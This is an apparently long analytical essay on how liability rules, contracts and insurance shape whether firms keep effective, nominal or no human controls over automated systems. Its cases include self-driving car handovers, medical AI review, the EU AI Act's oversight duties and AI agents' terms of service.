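Froomkin and colleagues expect hospitals to make this worse. At first a hospital pays for both the software and the doctors who check it. To save money, it then gives each doctor more cases, until they have time only for a basic reality check. The doctors' liability probably stays the same, and Froomkin and colleagues, borrowing Elish's term, call a doctor in this position a "crumple zone". Eventually the doctors rebel, the cost of their insurance cancels out the savings, or hospitals and insurers remove them from the process.

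This makes it hard to distinguish removing a control from keeping a nominal one. At first, the doctor's override is effective, but she doesn't use it because doing so is legally dangerous. After some years of deferring, she may lose the skill, and once the hospital has doubled her caseload, she lacks the time. The override is then nominal, though the button on her screen may look the same until the hospital removes her altogether, as it may eventually do.

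A researcher who counted buttons would therefore find that the hospital had kept the control, though the number of overrides might suggest that it had gone. But doctors should rarely override software that is rarely wrong, so it would be more useful to know how many of the software's mistakes they catch.

The argument is a prediction, and parts of it are doubtful. As Froomkin and colleagues say, a bad outcome isn't malpractice in itself, so a doctor who wrote down a good reason for disagreeing with the software might have a decent defence. The pressure they describe also depends on courts treating the software as the normal way to make a diagnosis, and Crootof and colleagues wrote in 2023 that using AI was still far from being the standard of care. They also cited research that found people did not yet regard doctors as liable for rejecting an AI's advice when that advice departed from standard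 care.

They consider two main ways to relieve it. Courts could protect doctors who override the software unless they were grossly negligent, though doctors might then override it too often and harm patients it had diagnosed correctly. Or the standard of care could require both the software and a meaningful review by a doctor. They favour the second option but accept that "meaningful" is vague and that using both will be expensive.

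### When nobody else is left to blame

A manufacturer that removes the human has nobody else to blame. Bertolini and Riccaboni themselves say that excluding people from driving, even as supervisors, would leave liability with the companies. Carmakers value being able to blame the driver. According to Robertson (2024), in *Litigating Partial Autonomy*, they claim that the driver is fully responsible when driver assistance fails, because the driver was supposed to be supervising it. They couldn't make this argument about a car with no steering wheel.

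Robertson thinks the carmakers are probably wrong about the law, partly because their own marketing encouraged drivers to trust these features. If courts agree with her, having a driver protects manufacturers from liability less than they hope, so they lose less protection by removing the steering wheel. Courts that recognize when controls are only nominal might therefore encourage some manufacturers to remove them.

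A firm that is confident in its system may also decide that it can afford the liability that comes with removing the controls. If its cars rarely crash, it has little blame to pass on to users, and without controls it no longer has to pay for crashes that users cause by taking over at the wrong moment. Bertolini and Riccaboni point out that a manufacturer can insure its whole fleet at once and recover much of the cost through the price. It also might not have to pay for every crash, since under ordinary product liability the victim still has to prove a defect, which is difficult and expensive. Some firms have accepted this liability, including companies that run robotaxis without steering wheels and a company that carries malpractice insurance for its eye-screening device, which gives a diagnosis without a doctor.

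A company can accept liability and still keep some controls. Waymo says it would answer for its cars' crashes, and it still lets passengers tell the car to pull over. Stopping a car is much simpler than driving it, and a passenger who stops it too early will usually cause only a delay.

If this reply is right, firms with the safest systems should be the first to remove the driver's controls, while those with worse systems keep a driver to share the blame. But a firm can be wrongly confident in its system, especially about rare accidents that haven't yet happened in testing. A start-up with few assets might not worry much about liability, because it would go bankrupt long before it had paid for a serious accident.

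## The case that well-drawn rules produce controls that work

A steering wheel that nobody could use in time protects a manufacturer only if courts count it as a chance to intervene. Some scholars think courts and legislatures should stop doing so. If drivers could be blamed only when they had a usable chance to prevent the harm, a manufacturer that wanted to share the blame would first have to build a control that works.

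The made-up car from the earlier example, with its expected accident cost of $10,000, shows how much this could change. Its manufacturer had no reason to fit $3,000 warnings that would halve the harm, because courts put most of the fault on the driver anyway. Now suppose courts put no fault on a driver who had no usable warning. Without the warnings, the manufacturer pays the full $10,000. With them, $5,000 of harm remains, and if courts put 60% of that on drivers who ignored a good warning, the manufacturer pays $2,000. The warnings now save it $8,000, so it fits them. (The incentive may even be too strong, since the manufacturer would gain from spending up to $8,000 to prevent $5,000 of harm.)

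The most detailed rules of this kind are in a model statute for legislatures to adopt. William Widen, the law professor who warned about Waymo's pull-over button, drafted it with Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University engineer who works on automated vehicle safety.

### The computer driver

Widen and Koopman (2023), in *Winning the Imitation Game*, propose the legal fiction of a "computer driver". Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, define a computer driver as a computer that controls a vehicle's steering and other motion on public roads, whether or not a human is watching as a backup. It would owe other road users the same duty of care as a human driver, and the manufacturer would be liable for any breach of that duty.

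Their example is a car whose manufacturer has invited the owner to take a nap. While he sleeps, the car runs a red light and kills a pedestrian on a crossing, and the police arrest the owner. A human driver who ran that light without an excuse would be negligent almost automatically, because it breaks a traffic law. The proposal treats the computer driver the same way, so the pedestrian's family can claim from the manufacturer without finding out what was wrong with the software. Koopman (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman*, told the US Congress that product liability claims for this technology can be expensive and difficult to pursue, and should be a last resort.

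The standard is a reasonable driver, which is stricter than an average driver because the average includes people who are drunk or texting. Koopman and Widen note that a manufacturer also couldn't defend itself by showing that its cars crash less often than people do. But if an attentive, sober human would have hit the pedestrian too, the computer driver wasn't negligent, even if a car with radar could have done better. The family would then have to prove a defect.

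### When responsibility moves to the human

The harder problem is when a human and a computer share the driving. Widen and Koopman (2023), in *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles*, divide driving into four modes: conventional, autonomous, testing and supervisory. The human is responsible in conventional mode and the manufacturer in autonomous mode. They would also hold the company responsible during testing, which would have made Uber responsible for Elaine Herzberg's death. Supervisory mode covers any car in which the computer steers and a human still has some role in safety, which includes both Level 2 and Level 3.

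In supervisory mode, the computer driver has the duty of care while it is steering. In AutoVision News' *The Moral Crumple Zone*, Koopman explained that the duty returns to the human if the car asks them to take over, or if they ignore a warning from the system that monitors their attention. In both cases the human first gets a ten-second grace period.

Widen and Koopman (2024), in *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicle*, would bar, as a matter of law, any finding that the human shared fault during that period. The manufacturer then couldn't ask a jury to decide whether a quicker person would have braked after four seconds. This rule would sometimes excuse a driver who could easily have braked, but it would be clear to everyone, and it would keep the manufacturer from using the complexity of the handover as a defense.

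The ten-second grace period comes from UN Regulation 157, a technical standard for automated lane keeping that European countries use to approve Level 3 cars. Widen and Koopman accept in JURIST that ten seconds may not always be enough, because a car could ask for help after putting the driver in a situation nobody could recover from. The driver has a duty of care once the grace period ends, but a driver who did everything a reasonable person could do has not breached it.

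### One handover, second by second

Suppose a Level 3 car is travelling at 90 kilometres an hour, or 25 metres a second, while its driver watches a film. Cones close the lane 300 metres ahead. The car can't work out where to go, so it makes a takeover request and holds its speed.

| Seconds after the request | Distance to the cones | What the driver is doing | Who has the duty of care |
|---|---|---|---|
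| 0 | 300 m | Watching the film | Computer driver |
| 3 | 225 m | Looking up | Computer driver |
| 6 | 150 m | Holding the wheel, looking for a gap in the next lane | Computer driver |
| 10 | 50 m | Still looking for a gap | Passes to the driver |
| 12 | 0 m | Hitting the cones | Driver |

If a van in front brakes four seconds into the grace period and the car runs into it, the manufacturer pays, just as a careless human would, and can't blame the driver for being slow to look up. Waiting until one second before the cones to switch the system off wouldn't reduce the manufacturer's liability, because the crash would still fall inside the grace period.

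The last two seconds show a weakness in a fixed period. At second ten the driver has 50 metres left. If the driver takes a second to react and then brakes hard, the car needs about 64 metres to stop, so the duty has passed to someone who can no longer stop in time. The driver could argue that no reasonable person could have avoided the cones by then, but the manufacturer could reply that the driver had already had ten seconds. The outcome would be uncertain.

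A manufacturer that didn't want to depend on that argument could make the car slow down as soon as it signalled the driver to take over. If it braked gently, losing two metres per second every second, it would be doing 18 kilometres an hour at second ten with 150 metres still to go, which would give the driver another 30 seconds at that speed. Supporters hope for this kind of design change, but a manufacturer has much less reason to make it if a steering wheel is enough to put the blame on the driver.

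However, Stanford CIS (2015), a centre for internet law, described building it as technically daunting, because the car has to drive itself for the several seconds a person may need to re-engage. It must do this in the situations that are hardest for it to handle, since those are the ones that trigger a request for the person to take over.

### Driver monitoring and plain hazards

A Level 2 car doesn't have to prompt the driver to take over, because the driver is supposed to notice the problem. Widen and Koopman therefore add two rules, which Koopman summarises in *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts* (2023). The car must monitor the driver effectively, and the driver must intervene when they can reasonably be expected to know they should.

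When someone blames an inattentive driver for a crash, Koopman's *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* suggests asking whether the monitoring system detected the inattention and, if it did, whether the car reduced the risk, for example by slowing down and eventually stopping somewhere safe. The Ford in San Antonio was bad at detecting inattention, because a glance of 0.2 seconds reset its timer. The car had not registered its driver ignoring a warning for ten seconds, so the monitoring rule would have left the duty of care with Ford.

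Ford could still have relied on the other rule, because any attentive driver would have seen the stationary Honda. But a driver who sees a hazard may not know that the car won't deal with it. If the car has braked for stopped traffic many times, the driver may reasonably wait for it to brake again, and by the time it is clear that the car won't, it may be too late to stop.

Koopman deals with this by separating limitations from misbehaviours. If a feature isn't designed to detect traffic lights, the driver soon learns to watch for them, so it is fair to expect the driver to brake. If a car stops correctly at 999 stop signs and drives through the next one, it is hard to believe that any human would be ready. He argues that a car that stops at most traffic lights may be more dangerous than one that stops at none. He would treat a sudden swerve that an ordinary driver couldn't correct as a design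 defect. The same goes for limits that people can't judge by eye, such as how faded a lane marking can be before the camera can no longer detect it. The car should detect when it reaches those limits and not continue.

This gives manufacturers a reason to make a feature's limits obvious, but it leaves juries much to decide. For example, a feature that handles stop signs correctly nine times in ten falls between Koopman's two cases, and it is unclear how alert its driver should be.

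Special rules also face political opposition. In April 2026 a Missouri senate committee was considering bills that would make someone liable for an automated vehicle's negligent driving as well as for its defects. Reason Foundation's *Missouri should not create special liability rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026) called such changes premature and unnecessary for safety. A legislature that waits will have more crashes to learn from, but Widen and Koopman expect courts without a statute to be slow and inconsistent.

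### Enacted laws in Britain, Germany and the EU

Britain, Germany and the EU have passed laws on handovers or human oversight. The German law has separate rules for cars with and without a driver.

| Law | What moves responsibility | What the interface must do |
|---|---|---|
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | The end of the period that a transition demand allows | Make the demand noticeable, leave enough time to respond, and cope safely if the person doesn't |
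| German Road Traffic Act, with a driver | A takeover request, or obvious signs that conditions no longer suit the system | Let the driver override at any time, and ask for a takeover with time to spare |
| German Road Traffic Act, without a driver | A prompt from the car to a technical supervisor | Reach a safe state unaided, propose manoeuvres, and send the data needed to judge them |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Nothing automatically, since developer and deployer each have their own duties | Let people understand, disregard, override and stop the system |

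The British law gives the most protection to the person in the driver's seat, whom it calls the user-in-charge. While an authorised self-driving feature is on, this person commits no offence if the car speeds or drives dangerously. A regulator can fine the company behind the feature or withdraw the authorisation. The person's immunity ends when the time allowed by a transition demand runs out, whether or not they have taken the wheel. The immunity covers only criminal liability. An injured person claims from the car's insurer under a separate 2018 law, and the insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

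British law also differs from Widen and Koopman's proposal on obvious hazards. The Law Commissions, whose 2022 report led to the Act, recommended that a self-driving car should not rely on its user to respond to anything except a transition demand. German drivers have a wider duty. Since 2017, drivers of highly automated cars in Germany have been allowed to turn their attention away from the road, but they must stay alert enough to take over without delay if the car asks, or if obvious circumstances show that it is no longer operating as intended. A German court might expect a driver to look up if other drivers are all hooting at the car, while a British user could wait for a transition demand.

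The British approach gives manufacturers a stronger incentive to make the car request a takeover when one is needed, because they can't excuse a missing request by arguing that the driver should have noticed the hazard. The German approach might prevent a few more crashes, since some hazards are obvious to a person but the car can't detect them. However, it makes watching a film legally riskier for the driver, who has to guess which hazards a court will later find obvious. German law also makes the facts easier to establish, because the car must record when control passed between it and the driver and when it asked the driver to take over.

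Neither law sets how many seconds a transition demand must last. The British government has to fill in much of the detail through secondary rules, and in 2025 it said it aimed to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027. Until those rules exist, a carmaker can't be sure how long a transition demand must last in Britain.

Germany's 2021 rules for driverless cars almost entirely avoid the problem of reaction time. A technical supervisor, usually in a control room, can switch the car off or approve a manoeuvre, but doesn't have to watch the car continuously. Suppose a driverless shuttle comes up behind a broken-down lorry and can pass only by crossing a solid line. The shuttle must stop safely by itself, propose a way round, and send the supervisor enough information to judge the proposal. The supervisor can take a minute to decide. If the supervisor approves a manoeuvre that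 would endanger people, the car must not carry it out. The supervisor's override is limited, but someone in an ordinary control room could use it well.

The British and German laws do little for people using Level 2 cars. Under the British Act, a car that needs someone to watch the road so that they can intervene immediately doesn't count as self-driving, so its driver gets no immunity. The drivers of the Xiaomi in Anhui and the Ford in San Antonio would have had no more protection than anyone else. Strict rules for handovers could also encourage a company to call its car Level 2, keep the driver responsible throughout, and never make a takeover request. Koopman describes a "Level 2 loophole" in American state laws, which regulate a car as autonomous only from Level 3 upwards. A company can avoid these laws by saying that a human supervises, even if its car drives just as a robotaxi would.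 Widen and Koopman's supervisory mode would close the loophole by applying the same rules to both levels.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Cars have their own EU approval rules, and the EU AI Act mainly concerns other systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses borrowers. Under Article 14, the developer of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

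A bank that buys credit-scoring software therefore can't meet its duties just by having a clerk click "confirm". The developer has to provide a screen that lets the clerk see what the score means and reject it, and the bank has to train the clerk and allow rejections. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) points to draft European Commission guidelines that take the same approach to classifying systems as high-risk. Under these guidelines, adding a person doesn't take a system out of the high-risk class if that person can't in fact overturn its output.

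None of this has had a chance to change much yet. The duties for systems in sensitive areas such as hiring and credit were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to Bauer, an amending law that came into force in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 and postponed the duties for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules to 2 August 2028. In 2025 the EU withdrew a proposal that would have made it easier for victims to prove their case against AI companies, though its new product liability rules also help with proof.

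Even once these laws are fully in force, they will be an imperfect test of whether liability rules can produce good controls, because they mostly require the controls directly, as a condition of selling or using the system. If British cars turn out to have excellent transition demands, this might be because a regulator insisted on them rather than because manufacturers feared lawsuits. Koopman's best example has the same problem. He told Congress that Mercedes launched its Level 3 car in Europe first precisely because UN Regulation 157 gave it a clear standard to meet. That suggests clear rules help companies build working handovers, but Regulation 157 is a technical standard and doesn't assign liability.

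### Oversight that no human can perform

A law can also require impossible oversight. Htin argues that a regulator who demands a task that people can't reliably do is "effectively mandating a breach of duty". Suppose a hospital buys software because it detects tumours from patterns of pixels that no human eye can see. If the law then requires a radiologist to check each result, more time and better training won't help her. People's attention also drifts when a system works well for hours. Htin's example is Sriwijaya Air Flight 182, which crashed in 2021 after its pilots didn't notice for several minutes that the automatic throttle had malfunctioned.

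This is a serious objection to Article 14. Under Widen and Koopman's rules, the manufacturer stays responsible if a control doesn't work. A developer covered by Article 14 can't just accept responsibility and leave the human out, because the law requires one. The developer might satisfy the regulator with training certificates and a stop button, and the law would then have made the radiologist an override in name only.

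Htin's reply is to put the duty on the companies. He uses a formula that American courts sometimes apply to negligence, under which a party is careless if a precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent:

B < P × L

Here B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss. For a radiologist who can't see the evidence, B is practically infinite, so she isn't negligent for failing to check it. But if a $20,000 display that shows when the software is unsure would prevent a one-in-ten chance of a $1 million loss, the hospital is negligent for not buying one.

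Htin would also expect deployers to design the work so that people stay involved. For example, a judge might have to write down reasons before seeing a computer's risk score, and staff would practise responding to the system's failures. If nobody could explain how the system caused a harm, courts would presume that the developer had been negligent unless it showed that it had followed a recognised risk-management process. That exception seems too lenient, because a developer could complete every step of such a process and still sell a control that nobody can use.

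Checking whether oversight works is also hard. Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, points out that a regulator can see whether a company has appointed and trained someone, but not whether that person would catch a mistake. Reviewers also tend to get worse at catching mistakes when the system is good. He cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians diagnosed knee injuries from scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. This suggests that trained reviewers can miss a large share of the mistakes they are there to catch, though the clinicians might have made more errors without the AI.

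Bauer thinks a company could show that its human backup was real by promising to pay clients if the backup failed. The payment would have to exceed the loss, because clients can't always prove a failure. If a failure costs a client $100,000 and the client can prove it only half the time, the company has to promise $200,000 for the client to break even on average. Courts in some countries won't enforce a payment so far above the actual loss, and Bauer knows of no court that has made an exception in order to keep humans capable. A regulator could test the backup more directly by planting known errors and counting how many the reviewers catch.

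Some controls will fail any such test. Supporters of well-drawn rules can accept this, even if the company then removes the human or abandons the product. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Self-Driving Vehicles*, some carmakers have retreated from Level 3 because it is unclear who would be liable when a takeover request comes too late or the driver doesn't respond. If those companies couldn't make the handover safe, their retreat is a good result. If they could have made it safe but didn't trust courts to recognise this, a clearer rule might have kept them working on Level 3.

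## The case that cost, speed and contracts matter more than liability

When Mercedes dropped its Level 3 driving feature, it cited weak demand and high production costs. People who doubt that liability matters much would expect this. In their view, a firm keeps people in a process while they are worth their wages and removes them when they slow it down, and liability rules only affect close decisions. Even when a court assigns a loss to one party, contracts and insurance may pass it to another.

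### Trading and content moderation

High-frequency trading firms buy and sell shares by computer, reacting to prices within millionths of a second. A person needs about a fifth of a second to react to something on a screen, so a firm that had someone approve each order would lose nearly every trade to a faster rival. Probably no liability rule would make those approvals worthwhile.

People kept some control over these systems as a whole, but it didn't always work. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the American broker Knight Capital sent millions of unwanted orders to the stock market in about 45 minutes. While looking for the fault, staff made things worse by removing new code from the servers where it was working correctly. Knight lost more than $460 million of its own money, so it already had a very strong financial reason to have an effective way of stopping the system. The case counts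 against the expectation that good controls will appear once firms have to pay for their accidents.

In content moderation, the main problem is volume. By 2019, users were uploading about 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute, or 720,000 hours a day. Watching it all once would take 90,000 people working eight-hour shifts. YouTube therefore relies on software to find most of the videos it removes.

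When the pandemic kept many of YouTube's reviewers away from work in March 2020, the company let software remove more videos without a human check. Removals rose from about 6 million in the first quarter to more than 11 million in the second, and the number of videos YouTube restored after appeals roughly quadrupled. It later gave reviewers some of the work back. American liability law hardly changed during this time, so a shortage of staff and then a surge in mistakes explain these changes better than liability does.

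But the law may have made it cheaper to do without reviewers. Section 230 protects American platforms from most claims over users' posts, whether or not a person checks them. A platform that had to pay for every mistake might have kept more staff. Laws can also restore human oversight where the volume is manageable. EU rules now require qualified staff to supervise platforms' decisions on users' complaints, which are far fewer than their posts.

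### When a reviewer is worth the cost

Suppose a shop uses an AI agent to decide a million refund requests a year. Paying reviewers $30 an hour to spend two minutes on each request would cost $1 million. The agent makes a serious mistake in one request per thousand, and each mistake costs a customer $200, so the mistakes cost customers $200,000 a year. The shop wouldn't hire the reviewers even if it had to pay for every mistake and the reviewers would catch them all.

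If each mistake cost $20,000, reviewers who caught half of them would prevent $10 million of harm, and the shop would hire them even if it paid for only a fifth of the harm. Liability changes the decision when the cost of a mistake is in a middle range. At $4,000 a mistake, the reviewers would prevent $2 million of harm, so the shop would hire them if it paid for all of the harm, but not if it paid for 40%. The sceptics are right only if most real decisions are far from this middle range.

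Some customers also buy AI because they want fewer people involved. Phil Dawson of Armilla, a specialist AI insurer, said in an article carried by TPI Media Group that the point of advanced AI is to "substantially replace human assistance and oversight in decisions". Designers also have a practical reason to limit reviews, one that would apply under almost any liability rule. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* advises customers to pause agents only for high-risk actions, because sending every action to a person "produces rubber-stamp approvals".

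### How contracts move a loss

A court decides who must compensate an injured person, but earlier contracts often determine who finally pays. One party may have promised to cover the other's losses (an indemnity), or the parties may have capped what one can recover from the other.

Terms of service for AI agents put much of the responsibility on users. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), which it updated in November, make people who use its agents "responsible for actions they take" and require them to provide "oversight appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", including reviewing what the agent does. Anthropic's consumer terms make users responsible for "all Actions", meaning what the service does on their behalf. But the provider designs the approval prompts and decides how much they show. A user who sees a one-line summary of a 40-step task has the same duty as one who sees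 every step.

Business customers have similar duties. Anthropic's *Commercial terms* leave the customer to judge whether the output suits its purpose, including when a person needs to review it. ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, reports that customers must also cover Anthropic's legal costs and damages if someone sues over the customers' inputs or violations of Anthropic's usage rules. ConductAtlas' *Limitation of Liability Cap* describes a cap on total liability equal to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and counts such clauses at 285 of 352 platforms.

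Suppose a small firm pays a provider $6,000 a year for an agent that manages its building. The agent leaves a valve open and floods the shop next door, causing $200,000 of damage. A court puts 70% of the fault on the provider and 30% on the firm. If the firm has agreed to indemnify the provider for such claims, it must pay the provider's $140,000 as well as its own $60,000. If the shopkeeper instead collects the whole sum from the firm, the contract's cap on the provider's liability lets the firm recover only $6,000. Either way, the firm bears at least $194,000 of the loss, so the court's split makes little difference.

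These terms don't bind the shopkeeper, who never agreed to them. OpenAI's terms for people who build custom chatbots divide responsibility only "as between you and OpenAI". The shopkeeper can still sue the provider in tort, and if the firm has gone bankrupt, its indemnity is worth little and the provider has to pay. Statutes also limit which liabilities companies can avoid by contract. Providers therefore have a reason to care about accidents, especially if their customers are too small to pay the damages.

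In theory, contracts could lead to better controls, because a firm that expects to bear the loss should look for a provider with better controls or demand a lower price. But the firm must be able to judge the controls and bargain over them, which consumers can rarely do. Loyal Agents surveyed the terms of four consumer AI products and found that paying for a subscription didn't materially change who carried the risk.

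OpenAI's contracts cover business customers against claims that the output infringes someone's intellectual property, but not if the customers disabled or ignored relevant safety features, or should have known that the output was infringing. This contractual override-based rule gives customers a reason to use the controls they have.

### Insurance and human review

Insurance can weaken the effect of liability by spreading losses. Suppose 100 similar clinics each expect $10,000 a year in claims over AI mistakes, and an insurer charges each of them the average. One clinic spends $3,000 a year to give its reviewers more time, which halves its claims. The average falls by only $50, so the clinic spends $3,000 to save $50. If the insurer checked how well each clinic's reviewers worked and priced its policy accordingly, the clinic's premium would fall by $5,000.

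Bauer (2026), in *Insuring the Fallback*, models this problem for a company that has promised to pay clients if its human backup fails. The company bears a share r of each payout and insures the rest. The insurer adds a markup λ to its premiums and has a probability q of finding out how capable the company's staff are. How strongly the company's costs depend on its own staff is then

ι = r + (1 + λ)(1 − r)q

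With r at 40% and λ at 25%, ι is 0.40 if the insurer never finds out and 1.15 if it always does. Bauer concludes that if an insurer doesn't check, more cover from it will not widen the range of jobs for which any one promise can distinguish capable companies from the rest. The numbers are illustrative, but it is plausible that an insurer has to look at a company's reviewers before it can reward the company for having good ones.

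Some insurers are declining to cover AI at all. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add three standard exclusions for generative AI, drafted by the insurance data company Verisk. The broadest removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" (which includes libel) arising from generative AI, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). Another removes only personal and advertising injury, and the third applies to cover for a firm's products and completed work. The definition of generative AI includes any model trained on data that can create content or responses, according to Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. In July, one of the people who wrote the exclusions didn't yet know how many insurers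 were adopting them.

As Verisk describes them, the exclusions apply whether or not a person reviewed the output. A firm without cover has more reason to prevent accidents because it must pay for them itself, but the exclusions don't favour human review over other precautions. In *AI and Policy Wordings*, Hopkins (2026) presented a broader specimen clause to a Lloyd's of London market forum. It excludes claims arising from any use of AI, including claims over a firm's inadequate AI training or procedures. An insurer that used this clause would have little reason to ask how well a firm's reviewers work.

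Other cover depends directly on keeping a human decision maker. Medical Protection, a membership organisation that helps clinicians facing legal claims, rules out help with AI systems over which the clinician has no oversight or final say (*New position*, 2025). This help is a membership benefit, not insurance, but losing it would still make removing the clinician costly. Medical Protection also requires members to stay within their own specialty, which helps ensure that they have the skill to disagree with the software. However, like California's rules, it sets no minimum time per case.

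Insurers of technology companies are applying similar pressure. They increasingly deny claims when an AI system makes promises its owner can't keep, citing clauses that exclude "unvetted machine-learning decisions", according to Risk Management Magazine's *Protecting Your Organization from AI Insurance Exclusions* (2026). Professional indemnity policies also commonly exclude losses when the firm has agreed to limit what it can recover from someone else, and most AI suppliers limit their liability, as Browne Jacobson's *Questions professional indemnity insurers should be asking about their clients' AI usage* points out. A firm that accepts a supplier's standard terms could therefore lose both its claim against the supplier and its insurance.

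A few insurers are starting to consider oversight when they set prices. Hopkins suggests asking applicants who will check the AI's output and what qualifications those people have. Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan report that underwriters, who assess risks for insurers, have begun asking about human-in-the-loop procedures, and expect the answers to affect premiums. Counterpart, which sells cover for AI mistakes, uses more than 2,000 data points to assess matters such as governance and responsible AI use, according to Business Insurance's *Counterpart offering expanded AI coverage*. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of the price depends on human reviewers.

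The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company wrote a standard for AI agents that includes sending high-risk outputs to a person, according to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*. It also accredits the auditors and uses the standard to price insurance. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* notes that the company earns commission on the premiums while a licensed insurer pays the claims. The company could therefore profit from certifying weak controls, at least until the insurer noticed the losses.

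### Bauer's model of pledges

These promised payments have to exceed the client's loss, because clients can't prove every failure. In *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, Bauer models how far the payments can exceed the loss before courts stop enforcing them.

The model assumes that a court will enforce more than the client's actual loss only if it accepts that keeping humans capable is a legitimate aim. It also assumes that courts accept this aim only in cases where such a promise would separate companies with capable staff from those without. Whether it would do so depends on how much people expect courts to enforce, so expectations can become self-fulfilling:

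next m = 1 + u × F(m)

Here m is the multiple of the loss that people expect courts to enforce, u is the most that courts might add to the basic loss, and F(m) is the share of cases in which promises would work at that multiple. Bauer sets u at 3 for England. If people expect 2.5 times the loss, promises work in about 77% of cases, and the expected multiple rises to 1 + 3 × 0.77, or about 3.3, and then to 4. If people expect 1.5 times the loss, promises work in only about 1% of cases, and the multiple falls to 1.03 and then to 1. The tipping point between these two outcomes is a multiple of 1.77.

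Losing insurance could push a market below that point, because a promise is worth no more than the company can pay. In one of Bauer's scenarios, an AI exclusion temporarily leaves companies able to pay only 1.5 times the loss. If this lasts three rounds of adjustment, the expected multiple eventually falls to 1 and stays there even after insurance returns. A gap of one round does no lasting damage.

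Bauer calibrated the model from legal sources and his own earlier work, not from data on real promises. The English figure comes from a case about default interest, not human oversight of AI, in which judges accepted a rate four times the standard one. With other settings, the tipping point ranges from 1.62 to 2.20. If a court ruled that keeping humans capable isn't a legitimate aim, the multiple would stay at 1. Companies might also avoid the problem by writing the promise as a price adjustment, which the rule against penalties doesn't cover.

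Bauer declares as interests his consultancy and a self-published book for practitioners that draws on this research. Companies that believe they need to prove their human backup is real are potential customers for both. A computer proof checker verified part of the mathematics, including the argument that returning insurance doesn't undo the collapse, but it can't show that the model's assumptions about courts are correct.

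## When removing a control pays and when keeping one does

Some people expect firms to keep a powerless human, while others expect them to remove the controls. Both groups assume that a firm wants to pay less for accidents, but they predict opposite designs because they make different assumptions about who ends up paying for the human's share of the blame. If someone else pays, the firm gains by having a human there, however little that person can do. If the firm pays, the human saves it money only by preventing accidents. If having a human brings liability that the firm would otherwise have escaped, the firm does better without one.

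### One system under four liability rules

Suppose a deployer's automated system would cause $10,000 of harm a year with no human involved. A nominal override costs $500 a year and prevents 10% of the harm. An effective one costs $3,000 a year and prevents 60%. The cost of the control plus the remaining harm is $10,000 with no control, $9,500 with the nominal override and $7,000 with the effective one. The effective override is therefore best for society, but the deployer considers only its own costs.

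| Liability rule | Deployer's cost with no control | With a nominal override | With an effective override | Cheapest for the deployer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any human present cuts the deployer's share to 30% | $10,000 | $3,200 | $4,200 | Nominal override |
| Only an effective override cuts the share to 30% | $10,000 | $9,500 | $4,200 | Effective override |
| The deployer always pays for everything | $10,000 | $9,500 | $7,000 | Effective override |
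| A deployer with a control pays for everything, and one without pays 20% | $2,000 | $9,500 | $7,000 | No control |

If the presence of any human is enough to shift liability, the deployer with a nominal override pays $500 for the control and 30% of the remaining $9,000 of harm. Upgrading to the effective override would cost another $2,500 and prevent another $5,000 of harm, but the deployer would save only 30% of that $5,000, or $1,500. The upgrade would pay for itself if the deployer's share were above 50%. In this example, courts therefore have to shift more than half of the loss to the human before the deployer prefers the nominal override to the effective one.

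Removal has a similar threshold. A deployer that must pay for all of the harm if it keeps a control will remove the control if doing so would reduce its share to less than 70%.

Two of the rules lead deployers to choose the effective override, but one of them depends on courts recognising it. If judges can't tell an effective override from a nominal one and are equally likely to grant the reduction for either, the nominal override becomes cheaper again once they grant it more than about 71% of the time. A rule that makes the deployer pay for everything avoids this problem, but it gives the human no financial reason to be careful.

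Kyle Logue proposes a rule of this kind in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*. He argues that manufacturers and deployers should pay for all physical injuries arising from the use of AI, regardless of fault. One reason he gives is that health and disability insurers don't charge people more for using risky AI products, so consumers have little financial reason to choose safer ones. As in Bertolini and Riccaboni's argument, a firm covered by his rule would still remove a control if people caused more harm with it than they prevented, but removing it would then be better for society too.

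### Employees, customers and contractors

Under vicarious liability, an employer is responsible for its employees' negligence even if the employer did nothing wrong. This removes most of the advantage of a nominal override. If the reviewer in the example is an employee, a court may put 70% of the fault on the reviewer and 30% on the deployer, but the deployer pays both shares. Its costs go back to $9,500 with the nominal override and $7,000 with the effective one. The deployer might be entitled to reclaim the money from the reviewer, but few employees could pay.

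A human who is only nominally in control protects a firm best when that person is a customer, an independent contractor or a professional with their own practice and insurance. A firm isn't normally liable for an independent contractor's negligence, although courts look at how the two work together as well as at what the contract calls them. When the customer is also the victim, their own fault can reduce the damages the firm owes. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) gives the example of someone who follows a driving route planned by AI despite knowing that it would expose them to serious hazards that another route would avoid. An English court would probably reduce that person's damages.

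A person who can override an AI system can shield its developer from liability without shielding her own employer. If a court blames a radiologist for accepting a mistake by diagnostic software, the hospital that employs her pays, and the developer may not. Yet the developer designed the screen on which she was supposed to catch the mistake. The hospital has a reason to want a better screen, but it can only buy different software, give her more time, or try to recover the money from the developer. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) notes that an English hospital could recover the money through an indemnity in the purchase contract or under a 1978 statute on sharing liability.

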